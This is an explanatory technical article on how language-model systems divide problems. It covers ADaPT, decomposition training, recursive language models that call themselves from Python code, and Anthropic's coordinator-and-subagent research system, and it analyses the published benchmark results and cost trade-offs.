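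The same loop can connect different models. In *Analyzing Modular Approaches for Visual Question Decomposition* (2023), a language model generates questions about a picture one at a time for a vision model to answer, using all the earlier answers, and determines when it has enough information.

When the questions are written in advance, a person can inspect them before the model answers any of them, and the number of calls is known. Choosing each question after seeing the previous answers suits problems where an early answer can change what is worth asking, but a wrong answer can then misdirect every later question.

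### Dividing only after a failure

All these methods divide every problem, including the ones a model could solve directly. *ADaPT* (Prasad, Koller and colleagues, 2023) lets an agent try the whole task first. If the agent reports failure, a planner writes a short plan, usually of three to five steps, and the agent tries each step. If a step fails, the planner writes a plan for that step too, down to a set depth.

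Suppose the task is to put a clean mug on a desk in an unfamiliar house. The mug might be on the counter or hidden in a cabinet, so nobody can tell beforehand whether it will be easy to find. ADaPT divides the search into smaller steps only if the agent fails to find a mug. The planner marks whether all the steps must succeed or only one. Here one is enough, so the agent checks the cabinet only if the counter has no mug.

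Prasad and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 on simulated household tasks (ALFWorld), online shopping (WebShop) and crafting Minecraft items (TextCraft). The table gives the percentage of tasks completed. ADaPT's ALFWorld score is the reported gain of 28.3 points added to the 43.3 scored by the agent that did not divide tasks.

| Method | ALFWorld | WebShop | TextCraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, no division | 43.3 | 32.0 | 19.0 |
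| Same agent, repeated attempts | 47.8 | 30.0 | 15.0 |
| Repeated attempts with notes on past failures | 57.5 | 35.0 | 32.0 |
| Fixed plan, then execution | 43.3 | 17.0 | 27.0 |
| ADaPT | 71.6 | 44.0 | 52.0 |

On WebShop, planning every task in advance nearly halved the success rate, while dividing tasks only after failure raised it. The fixed plans used different, more detailed prompts, so timing may not be the only reason for the difference. ADaPT could also use far more computation than simple repetition. With five-step plans and the depth of three used for ALFWorld and WebShop, it could start the agent 31 times on one task, compared with three for repetition. The method also depends on the agent detecting its own failures, because a task it wrongly reports as finished is never divided. Prasad and colleagues found that the agent's reports closely matched the real outcomes in their tests.

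Two differences may explain why ADaPT improved performance on TextCraft while Kim and colleagues' agent teams reduced it on PlanCraft, which also consists of Minecraft crafting tasks. GPT-3.5 alone completed only 19% of the TextCraft tasks, a far lower baseline than the newer models had on PlanCraft. ADaPT also split a task only when the agent could not manage it whole.

In *RL of Thoughts* (2025), a system can take several actions partway through a problem, including reasoning one step further and dividing the problem into subtasks. When it divides the problem, it works on each subtask using the results of the earlier ones, and only a summary goes into the reasoning that follows.

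### Models trained to reason at length

Developers have since trained models to write long chains of reasoning before they answer, and these models often divide problems without being told to. *Towards Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a survey, describes systematic problem decomposition as a pattern in the reasoning of OpenAI's o1. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting Science Report 2*, found that asking reasoning models to proceed in steps brought marginal gains and took 20% to 80% more time. The newsletter *Prompt Engineering, Summer 2026* (2026) puts those gains at 2.9% for o3-mini and 3.1% for o4-mini.

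Least-to-most prompting relies on worked examples, which have also lost value. Cheng, Pan and colleagues found in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* that, for strong models such as the Qwen2.5 series, worked examples improved mathematical reasoning no more than a plain instruction to reason did. Both studies concern step-by-step prompting, so they are only indirect evidence about explicit decomposition.

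Liang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs for Divide-and-Conquer Reasoning Elevates Test-Time Scalability*, tested decomposition itself on competition mathematics. One call writes a list of at least three subproblems. A second call solves them in order and then answers the original problem. Most of the models they tried, including ones trained for reasoning, did worse this way than with ordinary step-by-step reasoning. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fell from 5.6% to 0.4%. The newer Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 lost only 2.5 points, and Liang and colleagues then trained it further, in some runs on dividing problems and in others on ordinary reasoning:

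| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | Correct on one attempt | Correct at least once in 32 |
|---|---|---|
| No further training, step by step | 42.7% | 72.1% |
| No further training, divided | 40.2% | 71.9% |
| Trained step by step | 37.5% | 69.0% |
| Trained to divide | 46.1% | 75.3% |
| Trained step by step, hard problems only | 49.9% | 76.9% |
| Trained to divide, hard problems only | 51.3% | 81.6% |

The paper's main claim is that a model trained to divide problems scored 46.1%, 8.6 points above the 37.5% it scored with further step-by-step training. Much of that gap exists because the step-by-step training made the model worse. Compared with the model before any further training, learning to divide gained 3.4 points. In the runs on hard problems, where both kinds of training worked, the advantage of learning to divide was 1.4 points with a single attempt and 4.7 points with 32 attempts, which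 suggests that different lists of subproblems lead the model to try more varied solutions. These are small models and one kind of task, so the results may not hold for the largest current systems.

When training did not require a minimum number of subproblems, the model drifted towards solving the original problem directly, without writing any useful ones. *Adaptive Ability Decomposing for Unlocking Large Reasoning Model Effective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains one model to write subquestions without solving them and passes its list to another model that does the reasoning.

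A prompt may still help when its writer knows a good way to divide the problem and the model does not, as with the handwritten GSM8K subproblems. But even correct guidance does not reliably help. *The Value of a Prompt* (2026) estimated how much a correct first step helped a model that then reasoned for itself. The benefit was clear on only six of twelve problems.

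## Letting a model call itself on parts of its input

Some tasks are hard only because the input is too long. In 2021, Jeff Wu and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to summarise whole books by summarising short passages, then groups of those summaries, and so on until one summary covered the book. The researchers fixed this procedure in advance, and it worked only for summarising. Later systems, such as THREAD and Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, let a model start subagents and choose their tasks, but the model had to write out each subagent's instructions itself. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) proposed a scaffold in which the model instead writes a program that makes the model calls. They named the result a recursive language model, although the neural network inside it can be an ordinary one such as GPT-5.

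### A program that calls the model

The scaffold opens a Python session and stores the user's input there as a variable. The session also contains a function that sends text to a model and returns the reply. The main model, known as the root, receives a short description of the input instead of the input itself. The description gives the input's length, its opening characters and how to reach the rest.

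The root then writes code. The session runs it, keeps any variables it creates, and shows the root only a shortened version of its printed output. The root keeps writing code in response to what it sees until it marks a variable as the final answer. The scaffold then returns the contents of that variable to the user.

The code can call the model from inside a loop. To label every line of a long list, for example, the root could write:

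```python
labels = []
for i in range(0, len(lines), 100):
    batch = "\n".join(lines[i:i+100])
    labels.append(llm_query("Label each question:\n" + batch))
```

This program is four lines long whether the list has 800 entries or 800,000. The replies go into the variable `labels`, so they take up no room in the root's context window unless the root prints them.

The root's own history still grows a little with each turn. If each turn adds at most *c* tokens and the window holds *K* tokens, the root has about *K*/*c* turns. GPT-5's window in these experiments was 272,000 tokens, so at a hypothetical 2,000 tokens a turn, the root would have 136 turns. Each turn could start any number of calls.

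The recursion depth determines which calls the root model can make. At depth 0, it can run code but cannot call a model. At depth 1, it can also make plain model calls, which only return text. At depth 2, it can also start a recursive language model, with its own Python session, on part of the input.

### Three differences from an ordinary agent

Zhang and colleagues compare this algorithm with a weaker one that looks similar. The weaker algorithm can also run code, search and call other models, but it differs in where it keeps the input, how it produces the answer and how it starts those calls.

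A scaffold that puts the input straight into the context window can't fit an input longer than the window, and it has to compact the history when the window fills up. A root model that holds the input as a variable can split it, search it and pass it on without reading most of it.

The weaker scaffold also has the model write its answer token by token, so the answer can't be longer than the model's output limit. A recursive language model can use code to combine many replies into an answer and return it without writing it out token by token.

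Finally, the weaker scaffold treats running code and calling a model as separate actions, so the model must write out each call one at a time. Zhang and colleagues consider this perhaps the most important difference, because a model can delegate only a few tasks this way, while code that calls a model in a loop can delegate thousands.

### Counting the calls

Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark, OOLONG-Pairs, to make these differences matter. It adapts OOLONG, in which a model must label nearly every line of a long list and then answer a question about the labels. In OOLONG-Pairs, the model must find all pairs of entries that meet some condition.

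One task contains 787 general-knowledge questions, each with a date and the number of the user who asked it. Every question belongs to one of six categories, but the list does not show which. For example, "What does IOC stand for?" is an abbreviation question. The task is to list every pair of users who have each asked at least one question in either the "abbreviation" category or the "description or abstract concept" category.

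The 787 questions form 787 × 786 / 2 = 309,291 pairs. An agent that delegated each comparison in words would have to write a brief for every pair. Two nested loops could launch the comparisons instead, but so many calls would be slow and expensive. They are also unnecessary here, because whether two users match depends only on the labels of their questions. A model can label the questions first, and ordinary code can then find the matching pairs.

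| Way of dividing the work | Model calls |
|---|---|
| One call per pair of questions | 309,291 |
| One call per question | 787 |
| One call per 100 lines | 8 |

In a run that Zhang and colleagues describe, the open-weight model Qwen3-Coder split its input into batches of 100 lines. After eight calls, its code collected the labels for each user, found 131 users who met the condition and paired them in a nested loop. This gave 131 × 130 / 2 = 8,515 pairs and took two thousandths of a second.

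An agent could write eight briefs in prose by copying the questions into them, but it would then have difficulty listing all 8,515 pairs. At roughly eight tokens a pair, the list would take about 68,000 tokens, twice the length of the input. A baseline agent that could run code and call models, but had the input in its context window, scored 28.4 on this benchmark with GPT-5, while the recursive language model scored 58.0 at depth 1.

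The Qwen3-Coder run still failed. The model had its list of pairs in a variable but did not manage to return it in the form the scaffold required. It repeated the labelling several times, then wrote a wrong answer without using the stored list. The run cost $1.12.

### Context rot depends on the task

Zhang and colleagues show that context rot, usually described as an effect of length, also depends on how much of the input the task requires. They tested GPT-5 on three kinds of task, with inputs from 8,192 to 1,048,576 tokens. The first was to find a single phrase in unrelated text, where the amount of relevant material stays the same as the input grows. The second, OOLONG, requires almost every line, so the work grows in proportion to the length. In the third, OOLONG-Pairs, the number of pairs grows with the square of the length.

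GPT-5 kept finding the phrase in long inputs, but its accuracy on OOLONG fell as the input grew, and on OOLONG-Pairs it fell at even shorter lengths. The recursive version, at depth 1, declined more slowly and was consistently better on inputs longer than 16,384 tokens, about 6% of GPT-5's window. Window size is therefore a poor guide to how much material a model can use in one call.

But the OOLONG-Pairs result overstates the difficulty of reading long inputs, because the task also required very long answers. GPT-5 on its own scored 0.1 there with only 32,000 tokens of input. A cleaner test used 20 questions from BrowseComp-Plus and varied the number of documents in the input. GPT-5 on its own did worse as documents were added. The recursive version answered all 20 questions correctly with 1,000 documents, and 18 when it could not make sub-calls.

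### Keeping the input outside, and calling the model on it

The main comparison used four benchmarks. CodeQA has multiple-choice questions about software repositories, with up to 4.2 million tokens of code. BrowseComp-Plus supplied 1,000 documents for each question, totaling 6 to 11 million tokens. The OOLONG inputs had 131,000 tokens and the OOLONG-Pairs inputs had 32,000. GPT-5 was the root model, and the cheaper GPT-5-mini handled the sub-calls.

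The table gives scores out of 100, with the average cost of a run in brackets where the paper reports one. Zhang and colleagues tested OpenCode, an ordinary coding agent, with the input in its prompt and with the input in a file.

| System with GPT-5 | CodeQA | BrowseComp-Plus | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One plain call | 24.0 ($0.13) | 0.0 | 44.0 ($0.14) | 0.1 ($0.16) |
| Compaction | 58.0 ($1.31) | 70.5 ($0.57) | 46.0 ($0.13) | 0.1 ($0.13) |
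| OpenCode, input in prompt | 18.0 | 0.0 | 32.0 | 3.1 |
| OpenCode, input in file | 64.0 | 94.0 | 52.0 | 4.8 |
| Recursive, depth 0 | 58.0 ($0.18) | 88.0 ($0.44) | 36.0 ($0.37) | 43.9 ($0.69) |
| Recursive, depth 1 | 62.0 ($0.11) | 91.3 ($0.99) | 56.0 ($0.43) | 58.0 ($0.33) |
| Recursive, depth 2 | 66.0 ($0.15) | 92.0 ($0.55) | 56.5 ($1.10) | 65.5 ($0.33) |
| Recursive, depth 3 | 58.0 ($0.15) | 92.0 ($0.51) | 58.0 ($0.51) | 76.0 ($0.39) |

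On OOLONG, depth 1 raised the score from 44.0 to 56.0 at three times the cost of a plain call. The benchmark has 50 tasks, so the gain is equivalent to six more correct answers, which is encouraging but not decisive. On OOLONG-Pairs, the score rose from 0.1 to 58.0 at twice the cost. That benchmark has only 20 tasks, but the difference is too large to be due to chance.

Zhang and colleagues describe the costs as comparable to those of other methods. That is fair for the typical run, since the median recursive run was cheaper than the median plain call. But a few runs in which the model struggled to find an answer were far more expensive and raised the average, which matters more than the median to anyone paying for thousands of runs.

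Much of the improvement comes from keeping the input outside the context window. The two OpenCode rows show this most clearly, because they compare the same agent with and without the input in its context. Moving the input to a file raised the agent's score from 18 to 64 on CodeQA and from 0 to 94 on BrowseComp-Plus. The score of 94 is higher than the recursive model's 91.3 at depth 1, but only by four questions out of 150.

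Such questions may need little recursion, as one BrowseComp-Plus run shows. The question was who won the beauty pageant at a town festival named after a vegetable stew. GPT-5 used what it already knew to guess what the stew might be, then searched 8.3 million tokens for names such as "dinengdeng", a Filipino dish. This ordinary text search eliminated almost all of the material and found a promising passage in one document. One sub-call extracted the winner's name from it, and two more checked the name. The answer was correct, and the run cost eight cents.

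Recursion made a bigger difference on OOLONG. With the input in a variable but no sub-calls, the root scored 36.0, below the 44.0 of a plain call. Code can count labels but can't determine whether a question asks for a place or a person, so a root without sub-calls has to guess from keywords. Allowing sub-calls added 20 points on OOLONG and 14 on OOLONG-Pairs, where the score was already 43.9 without them. OpenCode scored only 4.8 on that benchmark even with the input in a file, perhaps because it still had to write out its own answers.

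Some of the 20 points on OOLONG may not require recursion either. *Recursive Language Models Meet Uncertainty* (2026) tested a variant that makes no sub-calls and instead uses signs of the model's uncertainty to revise its programs. On inputs of at least 131,000 tokens, with GPT-5 and Qwen3-Coder, sub-calls brought only marginal gains over this variant. Other ways of using extra computation could therefore provide some of the benefit of recursion.

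### Does deeper recursion help?

GPT-5 benefited most clearly from deeper recursion on OOLONG-Pairs, where its score rose from 58.0 at depth 1 to 76.0 at depth 3. On OOLONG it gained 2 points, or one task, and on CodeQA it first gained 4 points and then lost 8 as depth increased. The evidence for going beyond depth 1 with GPT-5 therefore comes mainly from the 20 tasks in OOLONG-Pairs.

Wang (2026), in *Think, But Don't Overthink*, repeated part of the study with two other open-weight models, DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2, and concluded that deeper recursion does harm. Wang was working from an earlier version of the original paper, which had no results for depth 2 or 3. The OOLONG scores from both studies look like this:

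| Model | Plain call | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 44.0 | 36.0 | 56.0 | 56.5 | 58.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 36.0 | 43.5 | 48.0 | 26.0 | 32.0 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 0.0 | – | 42.1 | 33.7 | – |
| Kimi K2 | 86.6 | – | 60.0 | 55.0 | – |

The studies' results differ less than their conclusions suggest. In the original study, Qwen3-Coder's score fell more at depth 2 than those of either of Wang's models, and GPT-5's barely changed. Wang ran each condition only once, on 20 questions, so Kimi K2's drop from depth 1 to depth 2 amounts to one question and DeepSeek's to fewer than two. GPT-5's large gain was on OOLONG-Pairs, which Wang did not test.

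Zhang and colleagues attribute Qwen3-Coder's losses to programming mistakes. Its runs contained syntax errors far more often than GPT-5's. At greater depth, each sub-call also has to write working code, so a run can break in more places. Wang's logs contain related failures. Kimi K2 returned a Python print statement instead of an answer, and DeepSeek spent more than twelve minutes on a question about which label was more common, writing a long analysis without giving the answer in the required form. A reasonable explanation is that extra depth helps only models that can operate the scaffold reliably. Neither study tests this directly, because they have no model in common.

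Wang also found that the scaffold can hurt on easy tasks. With a plain call, both models always found a number hidden in a long text. DeepSeek's accuracy fell to 85% at depth 1 and 70% at depth 2, and its average time rose from 3.6 to 89 and then 345 seconds. When asked for the "special magic numbers" in the text in one depth-2 run, DeepSeek listed the magic numbers of nuclear physics, which it knew from training. DeepSeek's percentages are each based on 20 answers, so the fall from 100% to 70% is unlikely to be chance, but the fall from 85% to 70% could be.

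DeepSeek's plain-call score on OOLONG in the table is 0.0 because, as Wang found, it worked out the answers but gave them inside long explanations, which the scoring rejected. Its rise to 42.1 is therefore weak evidence about reading long inputs. Kimi K2's plain-call score of 86.6 is more informative. Wang's inputs had at most 65,536 tokens, half the length of the original study's, and at that length Kimi K2 read well enough that dividing the input only lowered its score. This fits Kim and colleagues' finding that teams added little when a single agent already did well.

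The recursive calls can also go to complete agents instead of a plain model. In *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (Lumer and Paul, 2026), a parent agent writes a script that starts subagents with their own files, tools and plans. On 199 OOLONG questions with inputs of up to 4 million tokens, this system scored 81.4%, compared with 71.8% for OpenAI's coding agent Codex. Both systems used GPT-5, so a stronger model doesn't explain the difference, but the subagents may have used more computation.

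### Who finds the cut?

It is fairly obvious where to divide a list of 787 questions. Zhang and colleagues also tried LongCoT-mini, a set of problems in maths, chemistry, computer science, logic and chess that need long reasoning in which each part depends on others. The table gives the percentage of these problems that GPT-5.2 solved, with and without written hints on how to decompose them.

| GPT-5.2 | Overall | Maths | Chemistry | Computer science | Logic | Chess |
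|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain call | 38.7 | 26.0 | 37.0 | 40.4 | 53.6 | 36.6 |
| Plain call with hints | 28.6 | 37.0 | 27.0 | 32.0 | 19.1 | 30.0 |
| Recursive, depth 1 | 50.6 | 5.6 | 50.0 | 11.0 | 86.7 | 93.0 |
| Recursive with hints | 65.6 | 32.0 | 52.0 | 46.0 | 99.0 | 99.0 |

Without hints, the recursive model scored 12 points higher than a plain call overall, but far lower in maths and computer science. It could call itself on any part of a problem, but did so poorly in those two subjects. Adding hints raised the overall score from 50.6 to 65.6, mostly by improving results in those subjects.

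The hints are a page of instructions from the researchers. The root must first have one call list the subproblems and their dependencies, copying each question word for word. The root must then send out every subproblem whose inputs are ready, check the answers, and paste them into the briefs that need them. It must not do any maths itself. The researchers warn that thinking harder inside the programming environment scores about 0%, which suggests that they had seen runs fail this way.

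In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, people wrote the subproblems for each maths question by hand. Here, a model call found the pieces, and the instruction to copy questions verbatim implies that the problems often state them openly. But people still supplied the method, and GPT-5.2 performed much worse when it chose its own. The 15-point gain can't all come from dividing the problems better, because the hints also add checking.

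Giving a plain call the same kind of advice, without the instructions about sub-calls, lowered its overall score by 10 points but raised its maths score to 37.0, the highest of the four. So running the pieces of a maths problem in separate calls did not help, even with good advice on how to divide the problem.

Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-5 on OOLONG with different worked examples in its instructions. Examples of dividing an input improved both the model's first division and its final score, even when they were unrelated to the task. GPT-5 often recovered from a poor first division, but runs that began with a good one tended to do better.

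### Training a model to use recursion

Models such as GPT-5 were not trained to use this scaffold, and some of their failures come from unfamiliarity with it. Qwen3-Coder tended to make a separate call for every line, using thousands of calls for a simple task, until Zhang and colleagues added a warning to its instructions. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, struggled to write the code at all.

Zhang and colleagues therefore trained Qwen3-8B on about 1,000 runs in which Qwen3-Coder had acted as the root. The training covered only the root's job of inspecting the input, writing code and deciding when to make calls, because most calls are ordinary requests, such as labelling a batch of questions, that any general model can attempt. It took 48 GPU-hours on H100 chips. The resulting model, RLM-Qwen3-8B, improved on the original by a median of 28.3% over the four benchmarks, although the training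 tasks were unrelated to those benchmarks, and it ran more than three times as fast.

Some of this improvement probably came from learning the scaffold's rules. In Qwen3-Coder's runs, 16% of turns misused the command for giving a final answer and another 13% misused the command for returning a variable. A program corrected such mistakes before training, and Zhang and colleagues report that this made the trained model much better.

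*Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (2026) instead trains a model to solve one task in a chain per call and hand the next to a fresh call. The training chains consist of invented tasks, and a program supplies the sub-calls' answers, so no real sub-calls are needed. The data include 2,277 calls that solved their task and 202 that correctly stopped after two failures. Learning when to stop could help with the endless rechecking that Wang observed.

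In a further experiment, Zhang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a small Qwen3 model to find and reproduce repeated passages in a text. The training texts had up to 64,000 tokens and two relevant passages. The model also improved on texts of up to a million tokens with eight relevant passages.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, offer a possible reason why such training carries over to longer inputs. They ask whether a model learns better when it sees only the current subproblem, even if the whole history would fit in its window. Their recursive model comes from *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026), by three of the same authors. It has no Python session and instead writes a marker to open a subproblem, works on it in a fresh context, and passes back only the answer.

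The test problems were nested arithmetic expressions such as add(square(double(2)), 1), with only the last digit kept at each step. Doubling 2 gives 4, squaring 4 gives 16, which is cut to 6, and adding 1 gives 7. Yang and colleagues trained two small networks of the same design on the same worked solutions. One received the complete solution so far, as in chain-of-thought reasoning, and the other received only the current subproblem.

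The theory predicts little difference on new problems of the same kind as the training problems. Suppose a learner picks the shortest rule that fits *n* training examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, its error rate on similar examples is at most

(*L* ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / *n*

where *L* is the length in bits of the correct rule. For a 1,000-bit rule, 100,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the limit is 0.7%. A network that sees everything can work out which part is the current subproblem and ignore the rest, and Yang and colleagues prove that this lengthens the rule by no more than a constant factor, plus a constant. If it doubled *L*, the limit would still be only 1.4%.

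On other kinds of problem, a model that sees the full context can learn the wrong rule. Suppose the answer to an inner subproblem happens to equal the final answer in every training example. Copying that answer is a shorter rule than doing the calculation, and it fits all the examples. Yang and colleagues prove that if the network finds a rule shorter than any that uses only the current subproblem, it will answer at least one subproblem from its training data differently when that subproblem appears alone.

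They tested this by training on solutions of up to 595 tokens and then giving the networks longer ones:

| Length of solution, as a multiple of 595 tokens | Sees only the subproblem | Sees everything |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1 | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| 1 to 1.25 | 99.3% | 79.0% |
| 1.25 to 1.5 | 99.3% | 24.5% |
| 2 to 2.5 | 98.6% | 10.6% |
| 3 to 5 | 92.4% | 10.1% |
| over 5 | 76.4% | 9.7% |

The network that saw everything soon did no better than guessing one of the ten digits at random. In another test, Yang and colleagues planted a number that matched the answer during training but not afterwards. The network that saw everything gave the planted number 92.7% of the time and the right answer 7.0% of the time, while the network that saw only the subproblem was right 87.3% of the time.

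These networks had six layers and learned only artificial expressions, so the experiments were very different from GPT-5 reading a million tokens. The benefit also depends on the subproblems being familiar. The isolated network's accuracy fell to 76.4% on the longest solutions because some of their subproblems were longer than any it had seen in training.

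## Running subagents in parallel under a coordinator

Recursive language models divide a text that the user has already supplied. Most research questions don't come with a text, so the system has to find the material first, and early findings change what is worth looking for next. Developers usually give such work to a coordinator with subagents. Together, the agents can read more than fits in one context window and finish sooner than a single agent, but all task descriptions and findings pass through the coordinator, which limits both advantages.

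### Anthropic's research system

The Research feature of Claude, Anthropic's assistant, works this way. It searches the web and a user's own files, and Anthropic described its design in June 2025. A question goes through five stages:

1. The coordinator plans its approach and saves the plan to a memory outside its context window. The system cuts off the coordinator's history beyond 200,000 tokens, and the plan has to survive that.
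2. The coordinator starts several subagents, typically three to five at once, and gives each a piece of the question.
3. Each subagent searches, considers what it has found and what is still missing, and chooses its next search. It can use three or more tools at the same time.
4. The subagents return their findings. The coordinator combines them and decides whether it has enough. If not, it starts more subagents or changes its strategy.
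5. A separate citation agent goes through the report and the documents to find the passage that supports each claim.

Early versions of Anthropic's system often put far too much effort into easy questions, and some started 50 subagents for a simple query. Others searched endlessly for sources that did not exist, or had agents distracting each other with constant updates. Anthropic concluded that agents struggle to judge how much work a question deserves, so it wrote rules for this into the prompts. A simple fact is assigned one agent with 3 to 10 tool calls, and a direct comparison is assigned two to four subagents with 10 to 15 calls each. Complex research can have more than ten subagents, each with a clearly separate job.

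Long runs also need protection against ordinary software failures, because starting again would lose what the subagents had found. Anthropic's system saves checkpoints and resumes from them, and it tells an agent when a tool is failing so the agent can try something else. When engineers release an update, they keep the old version running alongside the new one, because some agents will be partway through a job.

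### What the extra tokens bought

On Anthropic's internal evaluation of research tasks, Claude Opus 4 coordinating Claude Sonnet 4 subagents outperformed Opus 4 working alone by 90.2%. The evaluation is unpublished, and Anthropic gives the relative gain without the two scores. If the maximum score is 100%, Opus 4 alone scored at most 52.6%, since a 90.2% gain on anything higher would exceed the maximum. The single agent therefore had a lot of room for improvement, which is when a team is most likely to help.

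The two systems did not have equal budgets. In Anthropic's data, agents typically use about 4 times as many tokens as chats, and multi-agent systems use about 15 times as many. A multi-agent system therefore uses nearly four times as many tokens as a single agent, which is close to the 3.85 times as many turns that Kim and colleagues measured for a coordinator. The difference in cost may be smaller, because Sonnet 4, which did the searching, costs less per token than Opus 4.

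Anthropic says that multi-agent systems work mainly because they help use enough tokens. It analysed scores on BrowseComp, OpenAI's benchmark of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web, and found that token use alone explained 80% of the variance. Adding the number of tool calls and the choice of model brought the total to 95%. This is a correlation, and Anthropic does not say in its post which systems or settings it compared. The result fits the view that the coordinator helped mainly by letting the system use more tokens than one context window could hold. A single agent with another way to use that many tokens might have closed much of the gap.

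Anthropic found that replacing Claude Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 4 improved performance more than doubling the older model's token budget did.

### Waiting for the slowest subagent

The 2025 system ran its subagents synchronously, so the coordinator waited for the whole group to finish before doing anything else. It could not redirect a subagent that had gone wrong, and one slow search could delay the entire system.

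The delay grows with the number of subagents. Suppose a lookup usually takes two minutes, but one in twenty takes ten because of a slow website or a dead end. A group of *n* subagents finishes in two minutes only if none of them is slow, which has a probability of 0.95ⁿ.

| Subagents | Chance that at least one is slow | Average length of the round | Same lookups one after another | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
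| 1 | 5% | 2.4 minutes | 2.4 minutes | 1 |
| 10 | 40% | 5.2 minutes | 24 minutes | 4.6 |
| 50 | 92% | 9.4 minutes | 120 minutes | 12.8 |

In a typical round of fifty, two or three subagents work for ten minutes while the others finish in two and then wait.

Asynchronous execution would avoid much of this waiting. The coordinator would read each report as it arrived and could start new subagents while others were still working. It could investigate two directors with similar names before the reports on the remaining boards arrived. Anthropic expected this to become worthwhile as models took on longer tasks, but it listed three difficulties: combining results that arrive at different times, keeping the agents' information consistent, and stopping errors from spreading. If an early report wrongly says that a director has resigned, the coordinator may start three more subagents on that basis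 before another report corrects it. Under the synchronous design, it would see both reports before starting any more subagents.

A simpler remedy is to limit how long a subagent may run. The coordinator then waits less, but it may get an unfinished report from the subagent with the hardest subtask.

### The part that stays serial

Some work can't run in parallel at all. The coordinator has to plan before anyone can search, and it has to have the findings before it can write the answer. If a share *s* of the original time is serial and *n* workers divide the rest equally, the speed-up is

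1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*n*)

Amdahl's law, a standard result about parallel computing, limits the speed-up from adding subagents. Suppose a job takes one agent ten minutes, including two minutes of planning and writing that can't be split among subagents. Ten subagents reduce the other eight minutes to 48 seconds, so the job takes 2.8 minutes and the speed-up is about 3.6. Fifty subagents raise it to about 4.6. The speed-up can't exceed 5 with any number of subagents, because planning and writing still take two minutes.

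The real limit is lower because the coordinator's work grows with the number of subagents. If it needs three seconds per subagent to write a brief and read a report, the same job takes 198 seconds with ten subagents and 280 seconds with fifty. The job finishes fastest with about a dozen.

Anthropic reports that running subagents and tools in parallel cut research time for complex questions by up to 90%, compared with an earlier version of the system that ran its searches one after another. This is at best a tenfold speed-up, which by Amdahl's law is possible only if less than a tenth of the original time went to work that could not be parallelized.

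Parallel subagents can be slower than a single model call. In *SPD-RAG*, Akay, Kartal and colleagues (2026) gave each document its own subagent and tested the system on 102 questions about financial reports or academic papers. Each question came with 200,000 to 250,000 tokens of documents. A coordinator first listed the facts to extract, the subagents searched their documents in parallel, and a final call combined the findings. This took 54.8 seconds on average, while one call that read all the documents took 45.6 seconds. Running the three stages in sequence added more time than the parallel searching saved.

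### Reports that fill the coordinator's window

The coordinator's context window must also have room for the subagents' reports. If 50 subagents each return 4,000 tokens, the reports total 200,000 tokens, which would fill the coordinator's entire window in Anthropic's research system and leave no room for the plan, the question or the answer. Cutting each report to 1,000 tokens reduces the total to 50,000, but then each subagent has to leave out more without knowing what the others have found.

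Another solution is to add a level of merging. Five extra agents could each condense ten of the 4,000-token reports into a single 4,000-token report, so the coordinator would receive 20,000 tokens. This adds another serial stage and another chance to lose a detail. Akay and colleagues built a version of this that groups similar reports into batches of up to 750,000 tokens, merges each batch, and repeats until one summary remains. In their tests all the reports fitted into one batch, so the repeated merging never took place, and its effect on accuracy is unknown.

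Even a single merge did not work as well as reading everything together. The table gives scores out of 100, judged by GPT-5. The searching agent in the last column could search all the documents but saw only the passages its searches returned.

| Type of question | Number | One call with all documents | One subagent per document | One searching agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding one fact | 27 | 86.6 | 74.2 | 73.4 |
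| Comparing figures | 15 | 42.7 | 42.2 | 23.3 |
| Grouping evidence from many documents | 49 | 67.1 | 57.2 | 16.7 |
| Chain of reasoning | 11 | 60.9 | 44.1 | 17.9 |
| All | 102 | 68.0 | 58.1 | 32.8 |

Subagents matched the single call on comparison questions, where a document's contribution can be a few numbers. They fell furthest behind it on questions that required chains of reasoning, where one document may determine what matters in another, although there were only eleven such questions. The subagents did far better than the searching agent on questions that needed evidence from many documents, because each document was certain to get some attention.

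The divided system cost 10 cents a question, 38% of the price of the single call. Most of the saving came from using a cheaper model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, for the subagents, since the system still used 206,000 tokens per question, compared with 255,000 for the single call. The lower score may be partly due to that weaker model, and partly due to the coordinator writing its instructions without seeing the documents or even their names. The documents filled only about a quarter of the larger model's context window. With a collection too big for any model's window, a single call would be impossible, and the comparison would be with the searching agent.

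### How many agents?

The arithmetic suggests that each task has a best number of agents, but it doesn't determine what that number is. Li, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, varied the number from one to eight with the same underlying model. No coordinator divided the task. All the agents worked on the same question, speaking in turn for three rounds, and each read everything said so far. The first agent then wrote the answer.

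Models with 7 or 8 billion parameters did not benefit from the discussion. The accuracy of the larger models, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, tended to rise and then fall as the number of agents grew. On abstract algebra, Qwen2.5-72B scored 61% with two agents, 73% with four and 65% with eight. The decline was steepest on logical reasoning, where Llama-3.1-70B lost 27 points between one agent and eight.

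The exact position of these peaks means little, because each subject had 17 questions, each answered three times. The three algebra scores correspond to 31, 37 and 33 correct answers out of 51. Li and colleagues also limit their claim of a rise and fall to systems in which at least two team sizes match or beat a single agent. With seven team sizes and so few questions, luck will sometimes satisfy that condition and put the highest score somewhere in the middle. The 27-point loss is harder to attribute to chance.

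More agents also meant longer conversations, so the decline could have been ordinary context rot. To test this, Li and colleagues padded every conversation to the same length with neutral filler. The algebra scores come from this test, and they still fell between four agents and eight, so length alone doesn't explain the drop. But filler is easier to ignore than seven other agents' arguments, so the test doesn't separate the difficulty of coordinating from the difficulty of reading a lot of relevant but conflicting text.

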